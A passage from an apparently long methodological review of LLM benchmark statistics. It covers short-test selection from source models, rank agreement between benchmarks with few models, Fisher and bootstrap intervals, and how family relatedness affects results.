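The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Some existing models, the source models, answer every item in the benchmark.
2. An analyst uses their answers to estimate each item's difficulty and other properties, or to group items that the models answered similarly.
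3. The analyst keeps a small number of items, such as the most informative ones or one from each group.
4. New models, the target models, answer only these items, and a formula converts their answers into a prediction of their scores on the full benchmark.

Two well-known methods, both from 2024, group the items into clusters. Anchor Points calculates how strongly the source models' confidence in the right answer correlates between every pair of items. It then clusters the items and keeps the most central one from each cluster, giving items from larger clusters more weight in the target model's score. The other method, tinyBenchmarks, first fits an IRT model and then clusters the items by their estimated properties. It used answers from a pool of 395 models, about 296 at a time, to choose 100 items, according to *MINCE* (2026), a paper on a rival method.

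Errors in estimates about items lead to errors in choosing them. The true correlation between two unrelated items is zero, but an estimate from N source models has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.33 for 10 models and 0.06 for 300. With 10 models, many unrelated items will therefore look similar.

Choosing items by discrimination has the same problem. If the true discriminations have a standard deviation of s and the estimates have a standard error of e, the share of a chosen item's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

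s² / (s² + e²)

In the earlier example, s was 0.2. With 100 models, e was 0.26, so about 37% of the advantage was real. With 12 models, e was 0.76, so about 6% was real.

A poor choice of items does limited harm. If an analyst picks items based on noise, they are close to a random sample of the benchmark, and a large enough random sample is a good short test.

### Ten source models or 300

In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how much the number of source models matters. They used published answers from several hundred models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). In each trial they drew between 10 and 300 source models at random, built short tests of 10 to 1,000 items, and tried them on other models from the same pool. They compared Anchor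 Points, tinyBenchmarks and two other selection methods with choosing items at random.

They measured the quality of a short test by its minimum detectable accuracy difference. They sorted all pairs of target models by the difference in accuracy on the full benchmark, in groups half a percentage point wide. For each group, they calculated how often the short test put the better model first. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest one at which this happened at least 80% of the time. If it is 6 points, the short test can be trusted to rank two models 6 points apart, but not two models 2 points apart.

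This definition probably makes small experiments look a little too good, because it uses the smallest difference that reaches 80%, and a group can reach 80% by luck. For 50 MMLU-Pro items chosen by Anchor Points, the estimate rose from 2.9 points after 10 trials to 4.1 after 100.

Adding source models helped only modestly on nearly all benchmarks and test lengths, whatever the method. The clearest gain came from increasing the source models from 10 to 50 for Anchor Points on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, and going beyond 50 did not help. Lengthening the test even slightly helped more than adding source models.

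This is less surprising than it sounds, because bad item estimates can do little harm if selecting items is only slightly better than sampling them at random. Yauney and colleagues also made prediction easier by randomly splitting models from one leaderboard into source and target groups. The Mistral descendants that Takayama and Shimizu noticed came from a public leaderboard of this kind. Ten models drawn from such a pool are likely to include relatives of many targets, so the result does not show that ten models are enough to build a test for a new generation of models.

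### Random sampling and the length of the test

Random sampling needs no source models. Yauney and colleagues found that it became competitive with the selection methods at about 250 items on the three larger benchmarks, and at 200 on GPQA. At that length, the minimum detectable difference was 2 points or less for every method.

Selection helped more on very short tests. With 10 items from MMLU, the minimum detectable difference was 20 points for random sampling and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points did best at this length, with a minimum of 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with almost 15 for the other methods. But no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA.

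With 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method, and Yauney and colleagues suspect that the way it clusters items is the reason. When it chose 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the clusters held half of all the items, so a few answers determined much of the estimated score.

Selection also requires source models to answer the full benchmark first. On MMLU-Pro, the minimum detectable difference was 4.1 points for 50 items chosen by Anchor Points, compared with 6.6 for 50 random items and 4.4 for 100. Random sampling would need roughly 120 items to match Anchor Points, so selection saves about 70 answers per target model. Having 10 source models answer all 12,032 items takes 120,320 answers, so selection would reduce the total number of answers only after about 1,700 target models. Selection makes most sense when the source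 models' answers already exist, as they do on public leaderboards.

### Models of similar ability

Developers often want to compare models with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 instruction-tuned models (trained to follow instructions) with 8 billion parameters each. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs differed by at most 5 points. With 25 items, every method had a minimum detectable difference of 5 points or more, so the short tests were unlikely to preserve about half of the comparisons.

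"Unlikely to be preserved" is a little misleading here. It means that the short test has less than an 80% chance of ranking the pair correctly, while guessing has a 50% chance. With 10 items, the best method correctly ranked two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro up to 65% of the time. That provides some information, but too little to decide which model to use. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs that differed by no more than 2 points.

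### Where short tests work well

Short tests are much better at separating models whose scores are far apart. When Yauney and colleagues compared models of about 7 billion parameters with models of about 70 billion, only 6.9% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. A test of 100 items can separate most of the rest. Short tests can also identify the best model in a group fairly well, because it tends to score well above most others, while models in the middle have scores close to those of many others. Yauney and colleagues think that even 10 well-chosen items can be enough to give a general sense of how good a model is.

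These short tests are particularly suitable for following a model through training, because early and late checkpoints can differ greatly. Hofmann and colleagues estimated item properties from 102 models, leaving out the six they wanted to follow and their relatives. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then chose each item based on the checkpoint's answers so far, giving stronger checkpoints harder items. This is called adaptive testing, and some human exams use it too.

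The Fluid Benchmarking paper used a checkpoint's performance on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark for the same skill. With 10 items per benchmark, the average error was 20.0 places for Anchor Points and 10.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. With 100 items the gap was smaller, with average errors of 9.8 places for tinyBenchmarks and 8.7 for Fluid Benchmarking. On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking gave better predictions and smoother training curves than random sampling did with fifty times as many items. This gain is much larger than Yauney and colleagues found for fixed tests, and it seems to come from both parts of the method, with IRT improving the predictions and adapting the items to the checkpoint reducing the noise.

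### Methods that need more source models

The number of source models matters more when a method has to learn a lot from them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats the task as an ordinary prediction problem. Its method picks items that are informative about the full score but don't duplicate one another, then fits a regression to predict that score from the answers. On benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the method had the smallest errors and the best rankings with 30 or 50 source models.

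It did poorly with very few source models because it could not identify the informative items. In that setting, a variant of tinyBenchmarks had the lowest errors, since it picks items that represent the whole benchmark and so depends less on finding the best ones, but it was still worse at ranking models. Another IRT method, metabench, also did poorly in these experiments. It was originally calibrated on more than 5,000 models.

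*Putting HUMANS first* (2026), an evaluation of audio models, had a similar result with even fewer source models. It used 12 models to choose items and six others to test the choice, and rotated the roles. Methods based on IRT or a learned prediction rule did worse than the best alternatives, possibly because they had overfitted, learning peculiarities of the 12 models that did not hold for others.

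*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks from their overall scores on 13 or 14 others. The average error was 11 to 21 percentage points with one training model and 4 to 10 points with the most models available, but the improvement levelled off beyond 64 models.

*MINCE* uses only seven source models to find how many items a test needs before its plain average is close to the full score. Seven models are more likely to be enough for this than for estimating the properties of thousands of items.

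### A perfect ranking of 12 models

Zhou and colleagues' neural IRT model, PSN-IRT, is at the other extreme, with four properties per item and only 12 models. To check how stable the ranking of the 12 models was, they set aside a fifth of the answers, divided these into two halves and ranked the models separately on each half. They report a Kendall's tau of 1.00 between the two rankings, which means they were identical. The short tests they later selected did not reach 1.00.

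Luck is not a plausible explanation, because 12 models can be ordered in 12! = 479,001,600 ways and two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly about twice in a billion tries. But the task was easy, because the 12 included four deliberately weak models and each half contained about 4,200 answers per model. A score of 70% on that many items has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The result mainly reflects the large number of items, and gives no evidence that PSN-IRT estimated the items' properties correctly.

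Comparison with other methods supports this interpretation. The plain Rasch model, fitted by maximum likelihood, also reached a tau of 1.00. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and one pair in the wrong order lowers tau to 0.97, so most of the differences between methods came from the order of a few pairs.

Zhou and colleagues checked their short tests against human preferences, using rankings from two websites where people compare models' answers. They selected items with high Fisher information, which measures how much an item's answer reveals about ability. The best short test had 1,000 items and a tau of 0.905 for the strong models, compared with 0.238 for the full set of items. These values correspond to seven models, which form 21 pairs. The short test ordered one pair differently from the human ranking, and the full set ordered eight differently.

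A perfect ranking of seven models would arise by chance once in 5,040 tries, and a ranking with at most one pair out of order once in 720. Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of choosing items at two test lengths, so the chance that at least one of the eight tries would misorder no more than one pair is about 1%. The improvement is probably more than luck, but seven models are too few to estimate its size. The short test also ranked models less accurately when weak models were included. Its tau fell to 0.689, which corresponds to seven misordered pairs among 10 models, compared with eight for the full set. If the same items were used in both comparisons, adding three weak models produced six new errors with the short test and none with the full set.

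The models in this comparison had also helped to choose the items, so the result does not show how the test would work on new models. With the same 12 models, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* found that items with high Fisher information did not reliably reproduce the full ranking better than random items. The number of properties estimated per item is another reason for caution. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a statistical model with four properties per item to the answers of about 170 AI models, it fit several benchmarks worse than a version with three, which is impossible if the fitting procedure has found the best solution.

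### Short safety tests from up to 192 models

The safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is a more favourable case, with up to 192 models and only two properties per item. In each of 20 trials, they used three quarters of the models to choose items and the rest to test the choice. They compared each short test with random tests that had the same number of items from each benchmark, so any advantage came from which items were chosen within each benchmark.

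In one study, eight benchmarks seemed to measure three underlying tendencies, and the researchers built a fixed 25-item test for each tendency. Together, the three tests contained less than 2% of all the items. Compared with random items, they reduced the error in the predicted score by 24% for strictness in refusing requests, 15% for truthfulness, and only 3% for the handling of potentially harmful requests about health and other topics.

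Adaptive tests did better. With about 10 items, or 1% to 3% of the full benchmark, they predicted scores on three individual benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than 10 random items did. The predicted rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ones. With 25 items the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 items random sampling was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks. Yauney and colleagues found the same pattern, but here random sampling caught up with far fewer items.

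The trials probably overstate how well these tests would work on unfamiliar models. The 192 models include 36 from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral, so a random split usually puts members of the same family on both sides. Splitting by family would be a harder test. When Bowyer and colleagues did this to evaluate their own method, it generally remained the best, but its lead over the others shrank.

### Finding wrong answer keys

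Choosing items also means excluding faulty ones, such as those with the wrong answer marked as correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. They had already excluded models with nearly identical patterns of right and wrong answers.

Land and Bikel's method fits each item twice. One version assumes that a very able model would always give the marked answer, and the other that it never would. If the second version explains the answers better, stronger models are moving away from the marked answer, and the item is suspicious. To check the results, they had a strong AI model, GPT-5.4, judge the items after seeing arguments for both answers. They then repeated the analysis with fewer models and counted how many of the 100 most suspicious items had the wrong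 answer marked. For comparison, they also ranked items by how many of the 10 most able models disagreed with the marked answer.

| Models | Wrong keys in the top 100, IRT method | Wrong keys in the top 100, simple count |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

The IRT method worked almost as well with half the models, but with 15 it was no better than counting, and with seven it was worse. Still, 71% is far better than picking items at random, since only about one item in 20 looked suspicious in the full analysis. A few models are enough to reveal a wrong answer key because it leaves an unusually clear pattern, in which strong models fail together where weaker ones succeed. Distinguishing a discrimination of 1.0 from one of 1.2 is much harder.

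Land and Bikel made the smaller sets by taking every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth model in order of ability, so even the small sets covered most of the range. This made them better than most real sets of that size. Fifteen mostly strong models from three developers would probably do worse. Land and Bikel also note that even the full set effectively contains fewer than 114 models, because some of them are related.

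### Targets stronger than the source models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) conclude in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* that predicting benchmark scores from short tests fails for frontier models, where it would be most useful. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, a random sample of items combined with a regression was hard to beat. When the new models were stronger, correcting the random sample's average gave consistently better results than the plain average, but the gains were generally modest.

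Part of the reason is that items chosen to suit the source models can be too easy for stronger ones. Suppose an analyst keeps 25 items on which a typical source model has a 50% chance. A new model whose ability is 3 logits higher has a 95% chance on each item and gets all 25 right 30% of the time. A model 4 logits higher gets all 25 right 64% of the time. The short test can barely distinguish these two models, while the full benchmark may have harder items that would. Bowyer and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their predictions, which were too low for the best models and too high for the worst. They advise against using such tests on models much better or worse than the source models.

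A short test chosen from older models' answers can misjudge a stronger model. Adding more older models would not fix this, because their answers don't show how stronger models answer. A random sample still includes some of the hard items, and its average can be used without assuming anything about how the new model resembles the old ones. For a new frontier model, a few hundred random items are therefore usually safer than a much smaller test built from older models' answers.

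## Checking whether two benchmarks agree with five to twenty models

A short test should rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. People who build a new benchmark often compare its ranking with that of an established one in the same way. They test a set of models on the new benchmark, look up the same models' scores on the old one, and calculate how well the two rankings agree. High agreement supports a claim that the new benchmark measures the same ability, perhaps more cheaply, and low agreement a claim that it measures something new.

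### Kendall's tau with five models

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of models is concordant if both benchmarks put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, n models and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The scores below are percentages from *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026). MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

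| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | 57.3 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B | 27.8 | 49.8 |

Five models form ten pairs. The benchmarks agree on the order of nine pairs and disagree only about the second and third models in the table, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If the DeepSeek model had solved four more of the 500 problems, tau would have been 1. One swapped pair changes tau by 0.2 with five models, compared with 0.03 with 12 models.

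The other common measure, Spearman's rho, uses the difference d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here rho is 0.9. It is usually further from zero than tau for the same data, so a rho of 0.8 means weaker agreement than a tau of 0.8.

Two unrelated rankings of five models have a tau of 0.8 or more about 4% of the time, and 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), an evaluation of conversations in European languages, compared its ranking of five models with four other rankings. Tau was 0.60 with LMArena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of web browsing. The ranking agreed with LMArena on only three more pairs of models than it did with BrowseComp. The paper sensibly describes the values as "descriptive rather than significant".

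### BenchBench and the choice of models

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) set out a standard procedure for this check, called benchmark agreement testing, and later work often starts from it. The paper analysed more than 50 benchmarks and over 200 models, and was released with BenchBench, a software package that carries out the procedure.

In their main experiment, they repeatedly drew random subsets of models and recalculated tau for the same two benchmarks. For the smallest subsets, tau had a standard deviation of almost 0.25. Agreement between Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, ranged from moderate (about 0.65) to near-perfect (0.99) depending on which models were selected.

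The data from Qian and colleagues show the same thing on a small scale. Across all 11 models they tested, the tau between MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 is 0.42. The average tau over all 462 possible sets of five models is also 0.42, but the five in the table give 0.8, another set gives 1, and a third gives −0.4.

The standard deviation fell as Perlitz and colleagues drew larger subsets, but this makes large subsets look somewhat more reliable than they are, because larger subsets overlap more. If two benchmarks have 20 models in common, any two subsets of 16 share at least 12 models, so their results will be similar even if a fresh set of 16 would give a very different answer.

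Agreement also depends on which established benchmark is used for comparison. Over 20 random models, version 2 of the Alpaca benchmark, which tests how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend combining several established benchmarks into one reference ranking. They also advise against fixed cut-offs for "high" agreement, such as 0.7 or 0.8, partly because ordinary (Pearson) correlations between scores were about 0.2 higher than tau. Instead, they recommend that a new benchmark agree with the reference about as well as other benchmarks of the same kind do.

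They recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, chosen at random from the whole range of sizes, designs and training methods. Following this advice alone reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.20, and following all their recommendations reduced it to 0.10.

### Why models of similar ability agree less

Perlitz and colleagues also compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in a ranking, such as the third to the seventh. Benchmarks agreed less on the neighbours, and the gap was largest for small sets. The 11 models above show the same pattern. The seven sets of five neighbours in the MMLU-Pro ranking have an average tau with MATH-500 of 0.11, and the top five have a tau of zero. The average for all sets of five is 0.42.

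Two benchmarks tend to agree less when the models being compared have similar abilities, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. A model's score on a benchmark reflects its general ability, its strengths and weaknesses specific to that benchmark, and some luck. When models differ widely in general ability, those differences mostly determine the ranking, and almost any two benchmarks will rank a frontier model above a tiny one. Among models of nearly equal ability, the other two factors vary just as much and largely determine the order.

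A textbook formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the correlation across all models is R, and that a narrower group has a standard deviation of scores on the first benchmark that is u times that of all models. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the narrower group is

r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

With the same two benchmarks, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 in a group of models with half the spread, and to 0.32 in a group with a quarter of the spread.

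*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers under various benchmarks and scoring rules. Models at the top and bottom mostly kept their places. The seven models with average ranks between about 6 and 10.5 moved much more, and the ranks of one of them, a model specialised for finance, spanned nine positions.

Following the advice to sample models from the whole range therefore makes the correlation more stable but also raises it, and the result may be of little use to a buyer choosing between close rivals. Perlitz and colleagues recognise this, and recommend also reporting the average agreement within groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. But a group of five has both a narrow range and too few models for a stable correlation.

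The effect of having few models is easily confused with the effect of a narrow range of scores. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and GPQA Diamond had a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models. The five models from before 2025 showed no measurable link, which the paper attributes to their narrow range of SWE-bench scores, from 16.8 to 49.0. But the range for the 29 later models was only slightly wider, from 42 to 81, so having five models instead of 29 seems at least as good an explanation.

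### Whether ten models are enough

Fisher's z transformation, which the background section used for 12 models, gives a rough test of the advice. The table shows 95% intervals for three observed correlations.

| Models | Observed 0.50 | Observed 0.80 | Observed 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| 15 | −0.02 to 0.81 | 0.49 to 0.93 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
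| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 0.97 |

The formula is for Pearson correlations, and intervals for Spearman's rho should be slightly wider. The formula also assumes that the models are independent. If ten models from a few families carry only as much information as six independent ones, an observed correlation of 0.80 has an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.98.

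Ten models are enough to show that two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.80 agree to some extent, but not that they agree strongly, which is usually what a benchmark's builder wants to claim. It takes about 75 models for the confidence interval around 0.80 to stay above 0.70. With fewer than ten, the calculation is hardly worth doing.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared academic and economic benchmarks. It used only benchmarks that shared more than 100 models with every other benchmark, to keep the standard error of each correlation below about 0.1. Some of the models counted separately are probably the same model with different settings, so the real error may be larger.

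A small set of models is most informative when two benchmarks agree almost perfectly, as a short version of a benchmark and the original can. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compared a small benchmark for document search systems with larger benchmarks, using the 18 to 24 models that each pair had in common. One comparison had a Spearman correlation of 0.973. Even with 18 models, the Fisher interval for this value is 0.93 to 0.99, so there is little doubt that the two rankings are close.

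A high correlation can depend on a few items. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models correlated with a ranking based on real changes at a rho of 0.92 (Fisher interval 0.73 to 0.98). Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered rho to 0.73 for the same 12 models. The Fisher interval does not account for uncertainty from the choice of items.

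Some agreement between two benchmarks is only weak evidence that they test the same thing. In the same study, ranking the models by price alone put 67% of the pairs in the right order, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.34 if there are no ties. More capable models tend to cost more and to do better on most tests, so a new benchmark will usually correlate positively with an old one even if they test quite different things.

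### Persuasion and manipulation in 2026

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, followed the advice to use at least ten models. They ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, from small open ones to frontier systems, and compared the rankings. They note that with 15 models a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. This error is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of models, so it would be 0.33 for ten models and 0.50 for five.

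For the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rho between two tests was 0.25. Two halves of the same test ranked the models similarly, so too few items cannot explain the low average. Correcting for the remaining noise raised it only to 0.29.

The 28 correlations between pairs of the eight tests all come from the same 15 models, so they aren't independent. If they were, their average would have a standard error of only about 0.05. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore used a jackknife, which recalculates the average with one model left out at a time, and got an interval of 0.00 to 0.50, equivalent to a standard error of about 0.13. The interval supports their conclusion that the tests agree only weakly, because its upper end is well below the 0.7 that they use as a standard for tests of the same thing. Its lower end is 0, so the tests may not agree at all.

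A single model can have a large effect in a set of this size. In a comparison of 15 models on eight tests, Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, because it refused to play. Leaving out that score, one of 120, raised the average correlation by 0.05. Leaving out all refused or empty attempts raised it by 0.09.

The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves and 0.00 among the five frontier models. They suggest that regulators should be concerned, because the choice of test may largely determine which frontier model looks most persuasive. This is plausible, and refusals could explain it, but five models are weak evidence. Their interval for the five models, −0.16 to 0.19, seems to come from resampling the items and not the models, so it is too narrow for a claim about frontier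 models in general. Restriction of range would also lower the correlation, because all five models are highly capable.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in settings such as bargaining, debate and sales. The correlation between rankings (rho) averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs formed by five of the settings, and they concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. The individual correlations ranged from −0.60, between debate and a game about sharing resources, to 0.55.

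With six models, the Fisher interval for a correlation of −0.60 is −0.95 to 0.41, and for 0.55 it is −0.47 to 0.94. A true correlation of 0.3 would fit both, so the differences between pairs of settings may be due to chance. The average correlation of 0.055 is more informative. Its standard error would be about 0.14 if the settings were unrelated, so it counts against a strong general tendency to manipulate but does not rule out a modest one. The study's 13,590 scenarios make the estimate of each model's manipulation rate more precise but do not help show whether such a tendency exists.

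### A correlation of −0.13 from 13 entries

Competitions often publish scores on one set of tasks and decide the final result on a hidden set. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a contest for industrial maintenance agents. In the plan-execution part, the correlation (rho) between the public and hidden scores of 13 entries was −0.13. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues concluded that public scores there "carry no signal" about hidden performance.

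A month later, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent benchmarks, calculated an interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for this correlation and called the result suggestive only. For the planning part, where 20 entries had a rho of 0.69, the interval was 0.35 to 0.87. The wide interval for the 13 entries supports the conclusion that agreement was not strong, but not the original claim that there was none.

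All 13 entries used the same model, Llama 3 70B. The teams changed the software around it, so the result is about their engineering.

Each phase also had only 11 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The 13 entries had only five different public scores. Noise of this size would pull the correlation towards zero even if the same entries really were better on both sets of tasks. The study needed more tasks to reduce this noise and more entries to narrow the interval.

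### Epoch AI's benchmark correlations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of rank correlations between benchmarks, including only those that share at least five models with each of the others. It reports a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, although its description of the data gives the number of benchmarks as 15. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between those in the same category.

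A correlation of 0.73 from five models has a Fisher interval of −0.43 to 0.98. Some benchmark pairs have more models, but a reader who looks up one pair in the table needs to know how many models its correlation is based on. The median correlation is more stable because it summarises more than 100 pairs, but many of them share models, so it is less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations come from relatively few observations and that the range of release dates matters. Its data for METR's Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, extend from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so a lower correlation for it could simply reflect the narrower range of models.

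Epoch AI uses the high overall agreement to justify a single capability index, which depends on a common factor underlying the correlations. Including models from a wide range of dates is reasonable for this index because it is meant to track progress over years. Such a range is less helpful for deciding whether one benchmark can replace another when comparing this month's models.

### Scores for the quality of benchmarks

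Qian and colleagues use agreement as one of three parts of a quality score for 15 benchmarks. Consistency (30% of the score) is a benchmark's average tau with the four others in its field. Discriminability (30%) measures how widely the benchmark spreads the models' scores. Alignment (40%) falls when a smaller model solves items that a larger one in the same family fails. The quality scores ranged from 0.40 for SIQA, a test of social reasoning, to 0.79 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

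These results come from 11 models in four families. Two of the families are generations of Alibaba's Qwen, and a third consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Only the two Llama models are unrelated to Qwen. Leaving them out raises the tau between MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 from 0.42 to 0.67, while leaving out the three Qwen2.5 models lowers it to 0.29.

Qian and colleagues count a consistency above 0.7 as high and below 0.4 as low. They also calculated bootstrap intervals, and for MMLU-Pro the interval was 0.21 to 0.85, which covers low, moderate and high. The intervals for all 15 benchmarks include 0.7. The data therefore cannot establish for any of them whether its consistency is above or below the line for "high". (Intervals of this width are normal. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a rho of 0.59 over 14 models had a bootstrap interval of 0.04 to 0.93.)

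The intervals for alignment are much narrower, typically less than 0.1 wide, because alignment averages over many items. But alignment also depends on the models. OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, scores 0.93 with only the two Llama models and 0.39 with only the three Qwen3 models. With another model family, its score could change by far more than the interval suggests.

Qian and colleagues also used the scores to select a shorter test with about 35% of the items. They checked it on three models that they had not used to calculate the scores, and these moved by an average of only one place in the overall ranking of 14. All three were base versions of Qwen2.5, so the check provides little evidence about models from other developers.

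## The bootstrap in a study of 53 models from 31 families

Qian and colleagues had models from only four families. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models from 31 families to see whether benchmarks with the same stated purpose, such as measuring reasoning or bias, rank models alike. They calculated bootstrap intervals sometimes by redrawing families and sometimes by redrawing items, and the two methods gave intervals of very different widths.

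### The benchmarks and the exclusions

Social scientists expect two tests of the same trait to agree closely, and tests of different traits to agree less. Desai and colleagues applied this idea to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They gave each a concept label based on what its creators said it measured. The 11 labels include reasoning, knowledge, bias, refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Each model answered up to 1,000 items per benchmark, and they compared benchmarks mainly by computing Spearman's rho between the models' rankings on two of them.

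The study dropped eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the score range, which was too small a difference to rank the models by. The other four required short written answers that exactly matched a reference, and on these, three models ranked differently than they did in HELM, which had also tested them.

Three models are very few for such a check, since two unrelated rankings of three models agree completely one time in six. On the ten shared benchmarks that stayed in the study, the average correlation with HELM's ranking was 0.74, so the ranking of the three models must have differed from HELM's on some of those too. The models' answers were better evidence. For one dropped benchmark, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items required a two-step route such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47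 got all 52 wrong.

This left 48 benchmarks for comparing rankings. An analysis of individual answers used the 37 of these that score each item as right or wrong.

### What the rankings showed

Excluding summarisation, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether or not they shared a label. Labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" therefore did not separate the benchmarks. But the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes almost any two capability benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so the labels might matter more among models of similar strength.

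The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks with the same label. Many pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, because a concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate. Refusal and over-refusal had a correlation of −0.42, which is expected if cautious models refuse more requests of all kinds.

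In a regression by Desai and colleagues on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept label did. The coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they divided formats only into those scored by an AI judge and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

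However, format and concept are hard to separate in this set. An AI judge scores every refusal benchmark except one multiple-choice test, and it scores none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The comparison therefore depends heavily on that one test, and adding more models would not change this. The bias benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison. The correlation between a benchmark's gender and race scores was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between two benchmarks' scores for the same group.

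### How to redraw items, models and families

The bootstrap uses the data at hand as a stand-in for the population. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the idea as estimating the population and then drawing samples from that estimate, in the same way as the real sample arose. To redraw the 31 families, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw 31 families at random, with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
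2. Build a new table with all the models of each drawn family, repeated as often as the family came up.
3. Rank the models in this table on every benchmark and recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the percentile interval, and their standard deviation is the bootstrap standard error.

To redraw models, the analyst draws 53 individual models in the first step and ignores their families. To redraw items, the analyst keeps all 53 models and draws as many items from each benchmark as it originally had.

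Each bootstrap resample should use the same redrawn items for all models. An unusually hard draw lowers every model's score, so drawing items separately for each model would create false differences between models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluation, uses the same drawn problems for all models and then redraws the runs within each problem, so its intervals cover chance variation in both problems and runs.

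| Redrawn | Held fixed | What the interval allows for |
|---|---|---|
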